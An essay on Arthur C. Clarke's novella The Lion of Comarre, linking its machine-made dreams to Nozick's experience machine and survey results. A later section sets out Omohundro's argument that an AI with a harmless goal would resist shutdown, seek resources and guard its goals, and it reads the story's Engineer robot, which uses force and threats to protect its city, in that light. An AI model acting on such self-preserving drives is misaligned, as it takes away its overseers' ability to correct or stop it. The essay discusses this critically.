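# Arthur C. Clarke's The Lion of Comarre: a story of perfect dreams made by machines

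## The novella and its plot

*The Lion of Comarre* is a science-fiction novella by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke. The American pulp magazine *Thrilling Wonder Stories* published it in August 1949. It is about Comarre, a hidden automatic city whose machines read visitors' wishes, even unconscious ones, and give them dreams in which all those wishes come true. Nobody has ever come back. Richard Peyton III, a young engineer, goes there to look for a lost invention. He falls asleep, wakes by luck, and has to decide what to do about the people who are still dreaming.

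Two later ideas, the experience machine and wireheading, make the story more interesting now than it probably looked in 1949. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the experience machine in 1974. It gives a person any experience he wants while he believes it is real. Wireheading means getting the inner signal of success directly, by brain stimulation in a person or by tampering with the reward in an AI system. Clarke wrote before either idea had a name, and his city fits neither exactly. But he put a whole society around his machine, which thought experiments rarely do, so the reader sees who goes in, who stays out and how a government handles the problem.

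### Publication and predecessors

Clarke gave the publishing history in a note to a later reprint. He wrote the story in June 1945. Walter Gillings, his first British editor, accepted it quickly and paid for it, but never had the chance to print it. Three years later Clarke's new agent, Scott Meredith, sold it to *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. Radio Archives, which offers the issue as an e-book, lists Clarke's story as one of three "novelets" alongside a short novel by Murray Leinster, with the tagline "Rebellious Richard Peyton probes a lost city's strange, subtle secret!" The notebook where Clarke logged his early work lists the story before his essay proposing geostationary satellites for worldwide broadcasting.

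The story then dropped out of sight until 1968, when Harcourt reprinted it in one volume with the better-known *Against the Fall of Night*. The SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C* records that *Against the Fall of Night* first appeared in *Startling* in November 1948 and that Clarke later expanded it into the novel *The City and the Stars* (1956). The two stories do not share an imagined future, but Clarke thought them a good match because in each a young man who does not fit into an over-perfect society goes in search of novelty and adventure. His description puts the young man at the centre and treats the dream city as one of the things he finds. Readers who come to the story from Nozick will put the dream city at the centre instead, but Clarke spends a good part of the story on stagnation and on the lion.

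Before Clarke's novella, *Thrilling Wonder Stories* had printed at least two stories about cities of dreamers under its earlier names. One is a novelette by Fletcher Pratt and Laurence Manning about people who live through machine-made experience, which Telltale Books' *The City of the Living Dead* traces to *Science Wonder Stories* for May 1930. Manning returned to the theme alone in "The City of Sleep" (*Wonder Stories*, May 1933). According to the summary in ITTDB, a database of time-travel fiction, that story is set around AD 15,000, when people choose their dreams in advance and sleep their lives away. A character in it counts 430 people still awake in one city, who have to feed themselves, supply the electricity and manage the dream records for more than a million sleepers.

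Clarke's note mentions neither story, so we don't know whether he had them in mind, but the comparison is still useful. Manning's dreamers face the practical objection that somebody has to stay awake to run the power station. Clarke removed that objection. Comarre repairs itself, needs nothing from the outside world and could run for millions of years, so a critic who thinks its sleepers are making a mistake has to explain what is wrong with the dreaming itself.

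### A world with nothing left to invent

Peyton lives in a civilisation that believes its work is complete. Machines hidden in walls or underground do all the physical work. Thinking machines handle routine government work, such as transport plans, production schedules and budgets. These ordinary robots have no initiative, intuition or emotion, so humans keep the top posts. The world has had five hundred years of peace and hardly any new inventions in that time. Astronomers still have plenty to do, but the best minds now become artists, philosophers, lawmakers and statesmen instead of going into laboratories.

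Peyton's father is a famous sculptor who works in synthetic marble. His grandfather, who looks sixty but is about 180, sits on the World Council, which governs Earth from an artificial moon. Peyton wants to be an engineer, which his father regards as mending broken robots, and the story opens with them quarrelling about it.

Peyton's father argues that earlier generations designed machines that supply everything people need, so there is no reason to fiddle with them. He challenges his son to name one important invention that the world still lacks. Peyton answers that even before they had electricity, people were saying everything had been invented. He adds that humans reached Pluto nine hundred years ago and have got no further. He asks when they will cross to the stars, and his father replies by asking who would want to.

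His father's reply is better than Peyton allows. Peyton has named a missing invention, but his father does not feel the lack of it, and history cannot show that he should. Peyton falls back on saying that only animals are content. Their argument has moved from engineering to whether a person who has everything he wants has any reason to go on. The builders of Comarre had given their own answer to that question five centuries earlier.

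The argument ends when the grandfather arrives to join it. Peyton jumps off the balcony, about three kilometres up, wearing a device that slows his fall. He then flies to Scientia, the scientists' city in the ocean.

### The Decadents

In Scientia, Peyton's friend Alan Henson, a geneticist, shows him two almost identical personality analyses that Henson has illegally. One is Peyton's, and the other belongs to Rolf Thordarsen, his direct ancestor twenty-two generations back and the greatest engineer who ever lived. Thordarsen built the first thinking machine and also Comarre, which Peyton had half believed to be a legend.

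Clarke uses this conversation to fill in the history. Once thinking machines had taken over administration as well as labour, people had more freedom than ever before. Some used it to search for beauty and truth. Others, the Decadents, believed that pleasure is the aim of life, and they began building cities where nobody would have to do anything but enjoy themselves.

Their argument goes roughly like this. The curse of Adam, the need to work to live, is over. Machines can now meet every need as soon as someone thinks of it, or even sooner, because thought analysers can read unconscious wishes. The aim of every human being is pleasure and the pursuit of happiness, and humanity has earned its share. People can therefore give up the endless struggle for knowledge and the blind urge to reach the stars.

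In Clarke's world the claims about work and machines are true, so the argument depends on the claim about the aim of life, which the Decadents assert without defending. Their opponents pursue beauty and truth without defending those aims either. The remark about having earned happiness is weaker than it sounds, since earlier generations did most of the work, but the Decadents hardly need it. If the machines can provide for everyone, nobody is worse off when some people choose to lie down and dream.

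Clarke compares the Decadents to the lotus-eaters of Homer's *Odyssey*, whose fruit makes Odysseus's scouts lose all desire to report back or go home. He also hints at a motive that the Decadents leave out of their manifesto. When Peyton later walks through the halls they decorated, he finds enormous skill but also weariness and disillusion behind it, and he comes away depressed. The Decadents seem more to have given up on something than to have discovered how good pleasure is. This is only a hint, though, and they could be weary and still be right about what makes life worth living.

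The Decadents built most of their cities in remote places on the inner planets, and Comarre was the only one on Earth. The cities flourished for about a century. Then the near-religious enthusiasm behind them faded, and the outside world lost track of them one by one.

Thordarsen had taken to the World Council a set of plans that would have changed human society, and he believed that without them humanity would reach a dead end. The Council rejected them because ordinary robots had only just found their place in civilisation, and it did not want to upset the stability that was slowly returning. The Decadents, who were good at finding disappointed geniuses, then recruited him. Thordarsen made their dream city possible, but he did not believe in its creed and never joined the sleepers.

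### Why the Council leaves the city standing

The Council knows where Comarre is and could destroy it. According to Henson, it prefers not to, because the belief that such a place exists helps keep society stable. Even this civilisation has some seriously disturbed people. The authorities put the idea of Comarre into their heads under hypnosis, and they go to look for it. They may never find it, but the search makes them harmless.

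The policy works through rumour, so the Council has to manage carefully what people know. It has edited the history books and destroyed the public record of the city's location. People still use the everyday phrase "gone to Comarre", though most have forgotten what it means. The Council has also put up automatic warnings around the city, which can turn back a tourist but are unlikely to stop anyone who knows what he is looking for.

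The arrangement is rather cold. The search itself keeps the unhappy out of trouble, so an empty building, or no building at all, would serve the Council's purposes just as well. Those purposes do not depend on whether the people who arrive are better off. The Council also does not seem to have asked whether a person would agree to spend years on a quest that somebody else had planted in his mind. The policy may be kinder than locking people up, but that depends on how the searchers fare, and Henson says nothing about that.

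Soon after the city's founding, the Council sent in agents to find out what was inside, and none of them returned. Henson rules out foul play because the agents sent messages saying they preferred to stay. He has seen some of these messages and calls them ecstatic. Something in Comarre could make a man forget his friends, his family and the whole outside world. The Council tried again when it was sure the original Decadents were dead, and once more about fifty years before Peyton's visit, but nobody came back from those attempts either.

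Messages like these are good evidence that the city has a very strong pull, since the agents had a job to do and every reason to be on their guard. They are much weaker evidence about whether staying was good for them. One would expect much the same ecstatic letters whether Comarre offers a better life or captures people and leaves them unable to care about anything else. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the letters should barely change a reader's opinion on that question.

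The fact that no one comes back is also weak evidence in Comarre's favor, though it looks more telling, because sleepers can't choose each morning whether to stay, as hotel guests can. Peyton wakes only because of a call from outside, and he concludes that if he slept there again he might never wake. The agents may have chosen to sleep once, or they may have dozed off as he did.

The Decadents also had good reason to make sure that the agents sent cheerful letters. Henson supposes they realised that the Council would destroy the city if it thought they were holding its people prisoner, and they owned machines that could read minds and fill them with experiences. This is far from proof of forgery, but a careful Council would have wanted to know when each agent wrote and in what state of mind, which Clarke never explains.

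The timing matters because John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that people who know both of two pleasures should judge which is better. An agent who wrote after a single night would still remember his old life clearly, so he would come close to being the judge Mill wanted. One who wrote after twenty years would not, since long-term sleepers forget that they ever lived anywhere else. Even Peyton would make a poor witness, because he keeps only the last few moments of his dream and a sense of loss.

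### Peyton's visit

Henson speaks for a group of scientists who think the long calm is only an interval and that too much stability will end in decay. They want Peyton to go to Comarre and recover whatever Thordarsen was working on. If he fails, they plan to perfect interstellar flight within fifty years and present the Council with the result. The Council has guessed the danger. Peyton's grandfather dictates a memorandum saying that the main thing is to make sure Peyton never finds the city.

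Comarre stands in the Great Reserve, a vast protected wilderness in Africa. An energy barrier keeps out aircraft, so Peyton lands at its edge by night and walks the last thirty kilometres. He has never known silence before, and it unnerves him so much that he switches on background music. At lunch a lion joins him. It is tame, wears an official metal band on one leg, and belongs to a strain that biologists have bred for intelligence. Peyton feeds it tinned meat, names it Leo and walks on with it past the Council's warnings, the last of which is about wild lions.

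The city is a terraced cone of black metal about eight hundred metres high. Peyton leaves Leo on the steps and walks into an opening too dark to see through. An instant later he is standing in the middle of a large room with no way back. A simple guide robot finds him and takes him up to the decorated halls. He asks whether anyone lives there, and the robot says yes, but they are asleep. By now Peyton can barely stay awake himself. The robot leads him to one of hundreds of identical doors, each marked with a poppy, and he lies down. He dreams of a Pacific island and is perfectly happy there until his friend Henson takes the risk of calling him, alarmed that Peyton's signal is more than an hour overdue.

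Once he is awake, Peyton works out roughly what has happened to him. He disables the guide robot so that a repair vehicle will come to collect it, and rides the vehicle down to the machine levels. There he finds the controls of the thought projectors, the machines that produced his dream of the island. He decides to wake everybody and then wreck the equipment so thoroughly that no robot can repair it. Two conscious, mind-reading robots called the Engineers maintain and protect the city, and one of them lifts Peyton away from the panel before he can touch a switch. Leo, whom Peyton has had brought inside, knocks the Engineer over. While it lies helpless, Peyton offers to leave Comarre undamaged if he may wake the sleepers and take away the plans for the Engineer's circuits.

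The robot accepts at once. Peyton wakes two men, but one cannot take in the waking world at all, and the other understands it perfectly well and wants to be left alone. Peyton had not foreseen this, and he abandons the rescue. The Engineer takes him to Thordarsen's study, untouched since Thordarsen died at his work, and hands him a thick notebook.

The message inside is for whoever has seen the city and escaped the traps that Thordarsen set for less intelligent beings. Thordarsen reasoned that such a person would be fit to carry his discovery to the world. He had broken down the barrier between man and machine, and the two must now share the future as equals. This way of sending a secret safely across the centuries is less brilliant than Peyton thinks. Comarre was supposed to select for intelligence, but Peyton, who is intelligent, lay down and dreamed like everyone else, and he has the notebook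 because a worried friend rang him up.

The Engineer sends Peyton and the lion back outside without waiting for a goodbye. Clarke says the notebook will start a Third Renaissance and overturn the Council's plans, though the Council does not know it yet. Peyton walks back through the Reserve, singing badly, and sleeps under the stars without dreaming. The projectors are still running behind him, as he had agreed they should.

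## How the city makes its dreams and what its robots do

Comarre needs several hours to prepare a dream, and its thought analysers start analysing Peyton as soon as he comes out of the forest. At the entrance he notices that the opening is darker than a hole in a shaded wall should be, so he tosses a coin through and hears it land. This falsely reassures him, because the circuits in the doorway react only to a human mind. Animals that wandered in have never triggered them. When Peyton steps through, the circuits move him instantly to a metal platform at the centre of a round room, forty metres from the nearest arch. He guesses that the builders had learned to transmit matter as radio transmits sound, and he realises that he cannot go back the same way without the machine's help.

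The analysers take a long time to go through a person's hopes, desires and fears, and Peyton makes their work harder by hurrying curiously from room to room. The city keeps him occupied in the meantime. He fights off sleep for about an hour, though something Clarke does not identify seems to be forcing it on him. Ordinary tiredness may have helped, since Peyton has walked thirty kilometres to get there. As he lies down, he recognises the sign on the door as a poppy, the old emblem of sleep, but he is too drowsy to work out why it is there, and the thought projectors then take over.

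Peyton has loved the sea all his life, and he once saw the Pacific islands from a low-flying aircraft. His favourite dream is of living on one. At first he has it as usual, only more vividly, and even in his sleep he thinks no dream has any right to be so real. When it stops, he lies with his eyes shut on a bed that has become hard and uncomfortable, bitterly disappointed and trying to get back to the dream. The noise that woke him was surf, and he is lying on sand.

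This false awakening is the cleverest part of the procedure, because people normally find out that they have been dreaming by waking up. The projectors make Peyton feel that he has woken, and he decides that a sane man cannot confuse reality with a dream, and that this is real. As he strolls along the beach towards a village where he expects to find his friends, he begins to forget his old life. He vaguely remembers a young engineer who wanted wisdom and fame, but not the man's name. Soon he is aware of no past or future. Afterwards he can recall only the last scene, in which he is beside the lagoon at night with a golden-haired woman.

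Peyton's dream ends by chance, when Alan Henson calls the communicator on the floor beside his bed. Perhaps no other sound could have reached him. Peyton cries out as he loses everything he loves, says something that satisfies Henson, and wonders who Henson is.

### Why the sleeper cannot tell

Once his head clears, Peyton works out a theory. The mind knows the world only through the senses. A machine can record thoughts and emotions, as earlier generations recorded sound on wire, and play them into another person's mind. If that person's body is unconscious and his senses are dulled, he takes the recording for reality. Peyton compares it to a perfect recording of a symphony, which no listener could tell from the performance. People had known this for centuries. He thinks the builders of Comarre went further and stored every sensation and experience a human mind can conceive, so that their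 machines could assemble any life from them.

The argument works if the recording is perfect, but the recording of Peyton's island has flaws. The moon always seems to be full, and the stars never twinkle or change position. An alert person who had spent a few weeks there should have found this odd.

Peyton later finds a better explanation in the control room, where a thought monitor lets an operator look into the sleepers' minds. From outside, he can see the flaws in their artificial worlds. The sleepers don't notice these flaws because the projectors paralyse their critical judgment while feeding them an endless stream of simple, vivid emotions. The dreams can therefore be fairly crude and still convince them. This makes the dreams harder to defend than a perfect forgery would be, since someone fooled by perfect evidence has at least used his judgment.

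Understanding how the dream was made does little to comfort Peyton. The island seemed completely real while he was on it, and he still feels the pain of leaving as he studies the machinery that produced it.

### Fifty sleepers and their wishes

The thought monitor looks like an old telephone switchboard with a strange insulated seat. It is the only machine Peyton has seen in the city that was clearly built for a human operator, and he supposes that the builders used it to set up their equipment. He dares to try it only because the panel has instructions. He sets the intensity well below the red danger line, above which he thinks the operator would go mad, but the first contact is still tremendous. He keeps his own personality, but another person's thoughts and images lie on top of his, as if his body were in two places at once.

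Comarre has room for thousands of sleepers, but only about fifty of its circuits still carry a sleeper's thoughts. Peyton spends almost an hour going through them, fascinated and repelled. He learns that everyone shares the wicked desires that sometimes surface in his own mind, and that the machines satisfy these as readily as innocent ones. The builders were not concerned with good and evil. He has little sympathy for the sleepers and means to wake them only out of duty. Then he realizes that he has forgotten almost all of his own dream, and that his hidden wishes may have been just as shameful. He pushes the thought away and goes back to the controls.

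His disgust is a weak argument. Clarke never says what the wishes are, and if the people in a dream are only images, acting on a cruel wish there hurts none of them. A defender of Comarre could say that a private dream is the best place for such wishes. A better objection, which also applies to innocent wishes, is that the city treats any desire it finds as an instruction.

A person can desire something without endorsing it, that is, without wanting to live by that desire after thinking it over with the facts in mind. Someone giving up smoking desires a cigarette but endorses not having one. Similarly, Peyton has often wished to spend his life on his island, but he knows that two months there would drive him back to civilisation half mad with boredom. He would probably endorse a holiday there, but the city gives him the island permanently.

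The machines also have to keep Peyton from getting bored once his wish comes true, so they remove the part of him that would tire of it. On the island, nothing is left of the restless man who wanted to conquer new fields of knowledge, and knowledge is no use to him there.

The machines gave Peyton a dream of island life, though they could presumably have found out what he really thought of it, since the analysers examine hopes and fears as well as desires. They could also have found the wish that brought him to Africa, to discover what Thordarsen had been working on. A dream in which he made the discovery and went home in triumph would have suited him very well. Clarke doesn't explain why the machines chose the beach. Perhaps dreams built from simple emotions can portray love and sunshine more easily than engineering.

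Endorsement is not a perfect guide either. People can endorse a miserable life even after careful thought, and some will choose the dream that way, as the Decadents apparently did. So the distinction does not show that the dream is bad for everyone, only that reading a man's wishes is no substitute for asking him what he wants done about them.

### Whether the visitors agreed

Clarke's narrator claims that the city works without deceit or malice. It impersonally does the job it was made for. Everyone who entered before Peyton accepted its gifts willingly, but he scorns them.

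The claim about malice is easy to accept, but the one about deceit depends on what the word means. If deceiving somebody requires intending to mislead him, perhaps simple machines cannot do it, but the people who designed the false awakening certainly could. Peyton later concludes that the city deceived him, and Thordarsen's message refers to the traps he laid there.

Peyton never willingly accepts a dream. He walks into the city to investigate it, and the machines begin reading his mind before he reaches the steps. Once he goes through the doorway, he can't get back out. When he asks whether anyone lives there, the robot tells him that they are sleeping, which is true but leaves out what he most needs to know. He lies down because he is exhausted, expecting to sleep for the night and continue his search in the morning.

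The narrator's case is stronger for the earlier visitors. Most of those who reached the entrance went in gladly, and a few lost their nerve and turned back, so they had a chance to refuse. Someone who has spent years looking for a city of dreams has some idea of what he will find there. But the World Council had planted the idea in some of them under hypnosis, and it is doubtful that any of them knew they would forget ever having lived elsewhere.

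The robot at Peyton's side could talk, and the city had several hours to spare. The robot could easily have told him what the beds were for and asked whether he wanted one.

### A-Five and the rule of obedience

The robot, A-Five, is a shiny cylinder on small wheels, with four lenses and no limbs. When it first tracks Peyton down, he is watching from a walkway three metres above it. Its instruments place him a few steps away, but its lenses show an empty room, so it rolls in small circles until he takes pity on it and climbs down. It then offers to take him anywhere he likes if he gives his orders in the usual robot vocabulary. Peyton had expected something more impressive from Thordarsen. Later he suspects that the builders kept it simple on purpose, since a complicated machine would have done the job no better.

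Robots in Clarke's world must obey any human being unless other humans have previously ordered them not to. Peyton runs into this exception after his dream, when he tells A-Five to take him to the thought projectors. The robot replies that it does not understand, and it stays where it is. The builders of Comarre have been dead for centuries, but their earlier orders still override his.

Peyton gets around A-Five's earlier orders by telling the robot to come closer and then not to move again until he says so. It obeys because no earlier order forbids standing still, and a list of forbidden orders covers only what somebody thought of in advance. Peyton then takes it apart with the tools he carries. Another robot of the same type later opens a locked door for him and brings the lion Leo down to the control room.

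Peyton reflects, with some irony, that even the projectors had obeyed him, since they carried out the silent orders of his unconscious mind. The projectors are flawed because they act on orders that a person does not know he has given and cannot take back, whereas A-Five waits for him to say what he wants.

### The Engineers

When Peyton reaches for the switches to shut down the dreams, four metal arms lift him from behind and set him down in the middle of the room. They belong to a robot more than two metres tall, which moves on a dozen thick tyres and has many tentacles and rods. Some of its limbs are repairing pieces of machinery, which Peyton guiltily recognises.

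Peyton at first concludes that a hostile human is somewhere in the city, because robots may refuse an order but cannot use force against a person unless a human mind is directly controlling them. He demands that the operator come out. The machine answers that he is already looking at the Engineer, and Peyton understands that it has a will and consciousness of its own.

Clarke clearly means the reader to believe that the Engineer is conscious. Its use of force alone would not prove this, since Thordarsen could have left the usual restriction out of a mindless machine, but it also talks like nothing else in the city. It calls the other machines "robots", as though it were not one. It reports Thordarsen's view that robots would one day be more intelligent than people, that a human being is only a very complicated robot, and that the gap between the two is no wider than the gap between people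 and the animals they came from. Yet the Engineer does not know what a bargain is and takes Leo for a dog. It has found the word "death" in Peyton's mind but does not know what it means, and as far as it could tell, Thordarsen had stopped when he died.

The Engineer handles breakdowns that the ordinary robots cannot repair. It could rebuild all of Comarre if necessary, and it stays still when everything is working. There are two Engineers so that each can repair the other, which has happened once, three hundred years before the story.

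The Engineer tells Peyton to leave and threatens to use force if he doesn't. Peyton wants to know how it works, so he plays for time, but it reads each plan before he has finished making it. It warns him that if he runs for the door, it will throw a power unit at his legs, and that at this range its aim will be off by less than half a centimetre. Then Leo, the lion, hits it at eighty kilometres an hour. The Engineer has been watching Peyton's mind for a plan, but it gets no warning of the attack because Peyton didn't expect it either.

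Peyton disables the first Engineer's limbs but leaves its neural circuits alone, because damaging them would be almost murder. He still has the second Engineer to worry about. He thinks that the robot could make trouble by turning out the lights, and the lights go out. He then tries to block his thoughts by doing difficult mathematics in his head.

When Peyton offers to spare the city in return for the sleepers and the circuits, the robot Engineer agrees almost at once because it can read in his mind that he intends to keep his word. It also finds the word "blackmail" there and asks what it means. Peyton cannot read the Engineer's mind, so he has to trust it, and it keeps its side of the bargain. A few minutes earlier it had refused to let him learn its secrets. Apparently it guarded them only to protect Comarre, and gave them up when doing so protected the city better.

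### Would conscious robots be unselfish?

The circuits are in Thordarsen's notebook, which has thousands of thin pages of notes on "subelectronics". The message at the front calls for humans and machines to share the future equally. It also asks the reader to entrust the contents to scientists and tell them to use the knowledge prudently.

Peyton tries to imagine a world in which all robots are conscious. He thinks they would complement human beings and have none of man's weaknesses, such as passion, selfishness and ambition. This differs from the equal share Thordarsen wrote about. Shortly before, Peyton had expected machines to remain slaves even after they became cleverer than their masters, and a complement is not obviously an equal. It is also hard to say what an equal share would mean for the Engineer, which stands idle whenever nothing is broken and shows no sign of wanting anything.

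The Engineer fits Peyton's description, and it bears him no grudge even after he has let a lion sit on it. But it also seized him and threatened to injure his legs because its task required it, which casts doubt on his assumption that a robot without selfish motives would be a good companion.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) turned this point into a general argument that a harmless goal does not make an artificial intelligence harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, his example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumes that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains this behavior in terms of utility, a number for how desirable an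 outcome is. A future in which the robot is unplugged has very low utility, so staying plugged in becomes a goal too, though nobody gave the robot that goal.

By the same reasoning, the robot will seek space, time, energy and matter, because they are useful for almost any purpose, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. It will also protect its goal from change, because a future version that preferred something else would neglect chess. In the talk, Omohundro compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can behave this way without being greedy or loving its own life. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very smart people still resisted the idea, although his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily.

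The argument explains why the Engineer would defend itself without any fear of death: a broken Engineer cannot look after Comarre. It explains the rest of the robot's behaviour less well. Nothing in the story suggests that the Engineers have tried to enlarge the city or gather more power in five hundred years. Thordarsen designed their system of mutual repair, so it is not evidence that they worked out the need for it themselves. They let Peyton spend hours tracing circuits, although the first Engineer had been reading his mind since he arrived. A machine that did everything it could to keep Comarre safe would hardly have let him go home with the notebook, as the Engineers did, when he knew where the projectors were, had friends who knew where the city was, and had told the Engineer that he would come back one day.

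This is consistent with Omohundro's claim that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Thordarsen may have counteracted them, or he may have built something closer to a caretaker with a list of duties than to a planner that weighs every possible future. Clarke also needed his hero to escape. The Engineer seems to behave well because of how Thordarsen designed it and the modest job he gave it, but Peyton credits the nature of robots. The scientists who receive the notebook will be able to give conscious machines much bigger jobs, and Thordarsen's message tells them to be prudent without explaining how.

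## Nozick's experience machine and the sleepers who refuse to wake

Peyton bargains for the right to wake the sleepers because he assumes they would be better off awake. Twenty-five years after the story appeared, Nozick defended something close to that assumption in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). There is no evidence that he had read Clarke.

### Nozick's argument

Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that he thinks and feels he is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while he floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain. He picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two. In the tank he believes it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so he need not stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether the reader would plug in.

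In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice to enter the machine permanent. This version is better, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, because the earlier one, with its breaks every two years, invites answers that miss the point. In one survey, 9% of the people who refused to enter said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

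Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind, witty or anything else in particular. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made, but the machine confines them to a man-made reality.

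His target is the mental-state theory, the view that how well a life goes for someone depends only on that person's experiences. The best-known version is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. A hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, but only because of how it feels to win one. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a mental-state theory is true, a life with better experiences is always better for the person who lives it.
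2. The machine can give a person better experiences than he would have outside.
3. So if a mental-state theory is true, he would be better off in the machine.
4. Most people would refuse to plug in, even when they think only of their own good.
5. The best explanation is that something besides experience, such as contact with reality, is good for them in itself.
6. So mental-state theories are probably false.

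For more than thirty years, most philosophers thought this was enough to refute hedonism. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run several surveys on the machine, listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that it was. The later dispute is mostly about the fifth step.

### How Comarre differs

Nozick's customer chooses his own experiences, while in Comarre the thought analysers choose them for the sleeper. In Nozick's 1974 version the customer can stop every two years, and in the 1989 version he at least knows that he is choosing for life. A sleeper in Comarre stays until he dies, unless someone calls him. As far as Nozick tells us, his machine removes only the memory of plugging in, but Comarre eventually removes all memory of the sleeper's earlier life. Nozick's customer also understands the offer he accepts, and Peyton never accepted such an offer.

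A reader can object to Comarre because it traps people and decides for them, without having any view on whether experience is all that matters. Disgust at Clarke's city is therefore weaker evidence against mental-state theories than refusing Nozick's machine. Nozick designed his example to remove other objections, so that readers could reject only the idea that experience is all that matters.

Memory loss raises another difficulty. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argued in 2014 that a machine offering exceptional experiences would have to interfere heavily with memory to make them convincing, because a man who knows he is nothing special would find it odd to rival Proust. With enough interference, the person enjoying the new life may no longer be the customer who plugged in, and the machine would then have done nothing for that customer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats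 this objection as a refusal to accept the terms of the example, since Nozick evidently means the customer to survive. Clarke does not assure readers that his sleepers survive in this sense. As Peyton falls asleep, the narrator remarks that the consciousness that had been Richard Peyton III ceased to exist. This is probably a flourish, because Peyton regains his will and character after Henson's call. The old sleepers never regain theirs.

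Nozick's point about man-made reality seems to apply to Comarre more strongly than his others. Every dream comes from the builders' store of experiences, so a sleeper can never discover anything that nobody had thought of. Most of the sleepers might not miss such discoveries, but Peyton would lose what he most wants.

Peyton would not do much in his dream either. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on interactive virtual worlds, where "you make real choices rather than simply living out a script". Without his critical judgment, he could hardly make a serious choice about anyone on his island.

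### The two wakings

The second Engineer leads Peyton to a door that looks like all the others. The old man on the bed inside breathes so slowly that Peyton at first thinks he is dead. Peyton tells the robot to wake him, and somewhere far below a projector stops.

The old man stares through Peyton with feverish eyes, pouring out words Peyton can barely follow and shouting names that might belong to people or places. Peyton shouts back that the old man has returned to reality. The old man then seems to notice him, asks who he is, and decides before Peyton can answer that this must be a nightmare. He begs Peyton to go away and let him wake up. Peyton puts a hand on his shoulder and tells him he is already awake, but the old man keeps calling for Nyran and Cressidor, whom he cannot find. Peyton bears it as long as he can, then tells the robot to put the old man back to sleep.

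Peyton thinks the man is mad. The Engineer disagrees, and asks him to imagine moving to a distant country, living there in a completely different way and forgetting his old life. If a miracle suddenly returned him to that old life, he would behave just as the man does. The robot got this comparison from Thordarsen, in a conversation it seems to regard as recent, though it happened about five hundred years earlier. At the time of that conversation, some of the sleepers had already been in trance for twenty years.

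The old man has made the reverse of Peyton's mistake. He is as sure that reality is a dream as Peyton was, on the beach, that a sane man could not confuse the two. His plea is poor evidence about which life is better for him, because he does not know that there are two lives to compare. But it does show that he would lose everyone he loves and nearly everything he remembers if he woke. That is a good reason to leave him alone now, even if he should never have gone in.

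The Engineer says only the most recent arrivals still remember their former lives, so Peyton asks to see one. The man is no older than forty and came a few weeks ago, the first visitor in many years. His eyes open slowly and show surprise and sadness but no madness. He asks Peyton who he is and why he has called him back. Peyton explains that he has just escaped from the projectors and wants to free everyone who can still be saved.

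The man laughs bitterly and asks what he needs saving from. He says it took him forty years to escape the world, and now Peyton wants to drag him back. Peyton asks whether he really thinks this make-believe is better than reality. The man replies that Comarre is reality to him, that the world never gave him anything, and that he has found peace here and needs nothing else. As Peyton leaves, he hears the man lie down again with a sigh of relief.

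Peyton now admits to himself that he wanted to wake the sleepers to convince himself that Comarre was evil, though in the control room he had called it duty. He no longer believes that Comarre is evil. He thinks the world will always offer some people only sorrow and disillusion, even in Utopia. This was true of most of humanity a thousand years earlier, and the number of such people will go on falling. He sees no reason to condemn Comarre if it gives those who remain their only hope of peace.

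That is a lot to conclude from one short conversation. It also defends only a refuge for people who have tried the world and want to leave it. Comarre kept the World Council's agents too, and it would have kept Peyton, whom the world suited fairly well.

### People who are already in the machine

The man's answer does not refute Nozick, who is asking people with ordinary lives, not miserable ones. But it raises the awkward question of whether people who refuse to enter the machine would be just as reluctant to leave if they were already inside. Psychologists call this tendency status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are.

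In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the example to check for it. Felipe De Brigard did so in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine. He varied what they learned about the life outside. In the prison version, which *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes in part, an official apologises because the company has connected the wrong person. The customer can return to his real life or stay, and if he stays, the company will erase his memory of the conversation.

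| Life outside the machine | Students who would go back to it |
|---|---|
| No details | 54% |
| Not at all like the life so far | 41% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concludes that people dislike leaving the life they already live, whether or not it is virtual. If so, the fact that they refuse to enter Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value contact with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may contribute to their refusal.

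The groups had only about 24 students each, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The prison result is unsurprising, since people will give up a good deal to stay out of prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down a life that offered both luxury and reality. This is awkward for both sides, since someone who cares only about experience should presumably take the money, and so should someone who cares about reality.

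Bias could explain this, but so could love. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine also loses all his relationships. His friends and family may be simulations, but he has known them all his life. It would be strange to attribute the old man's cries for Nyran and Cressidor to a bias towards the familiar.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to write a question that favoured neither side. He surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students, with one of seven scenarios on each survey sheet. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. In his final scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now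 choose one or the other for good. Students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine.

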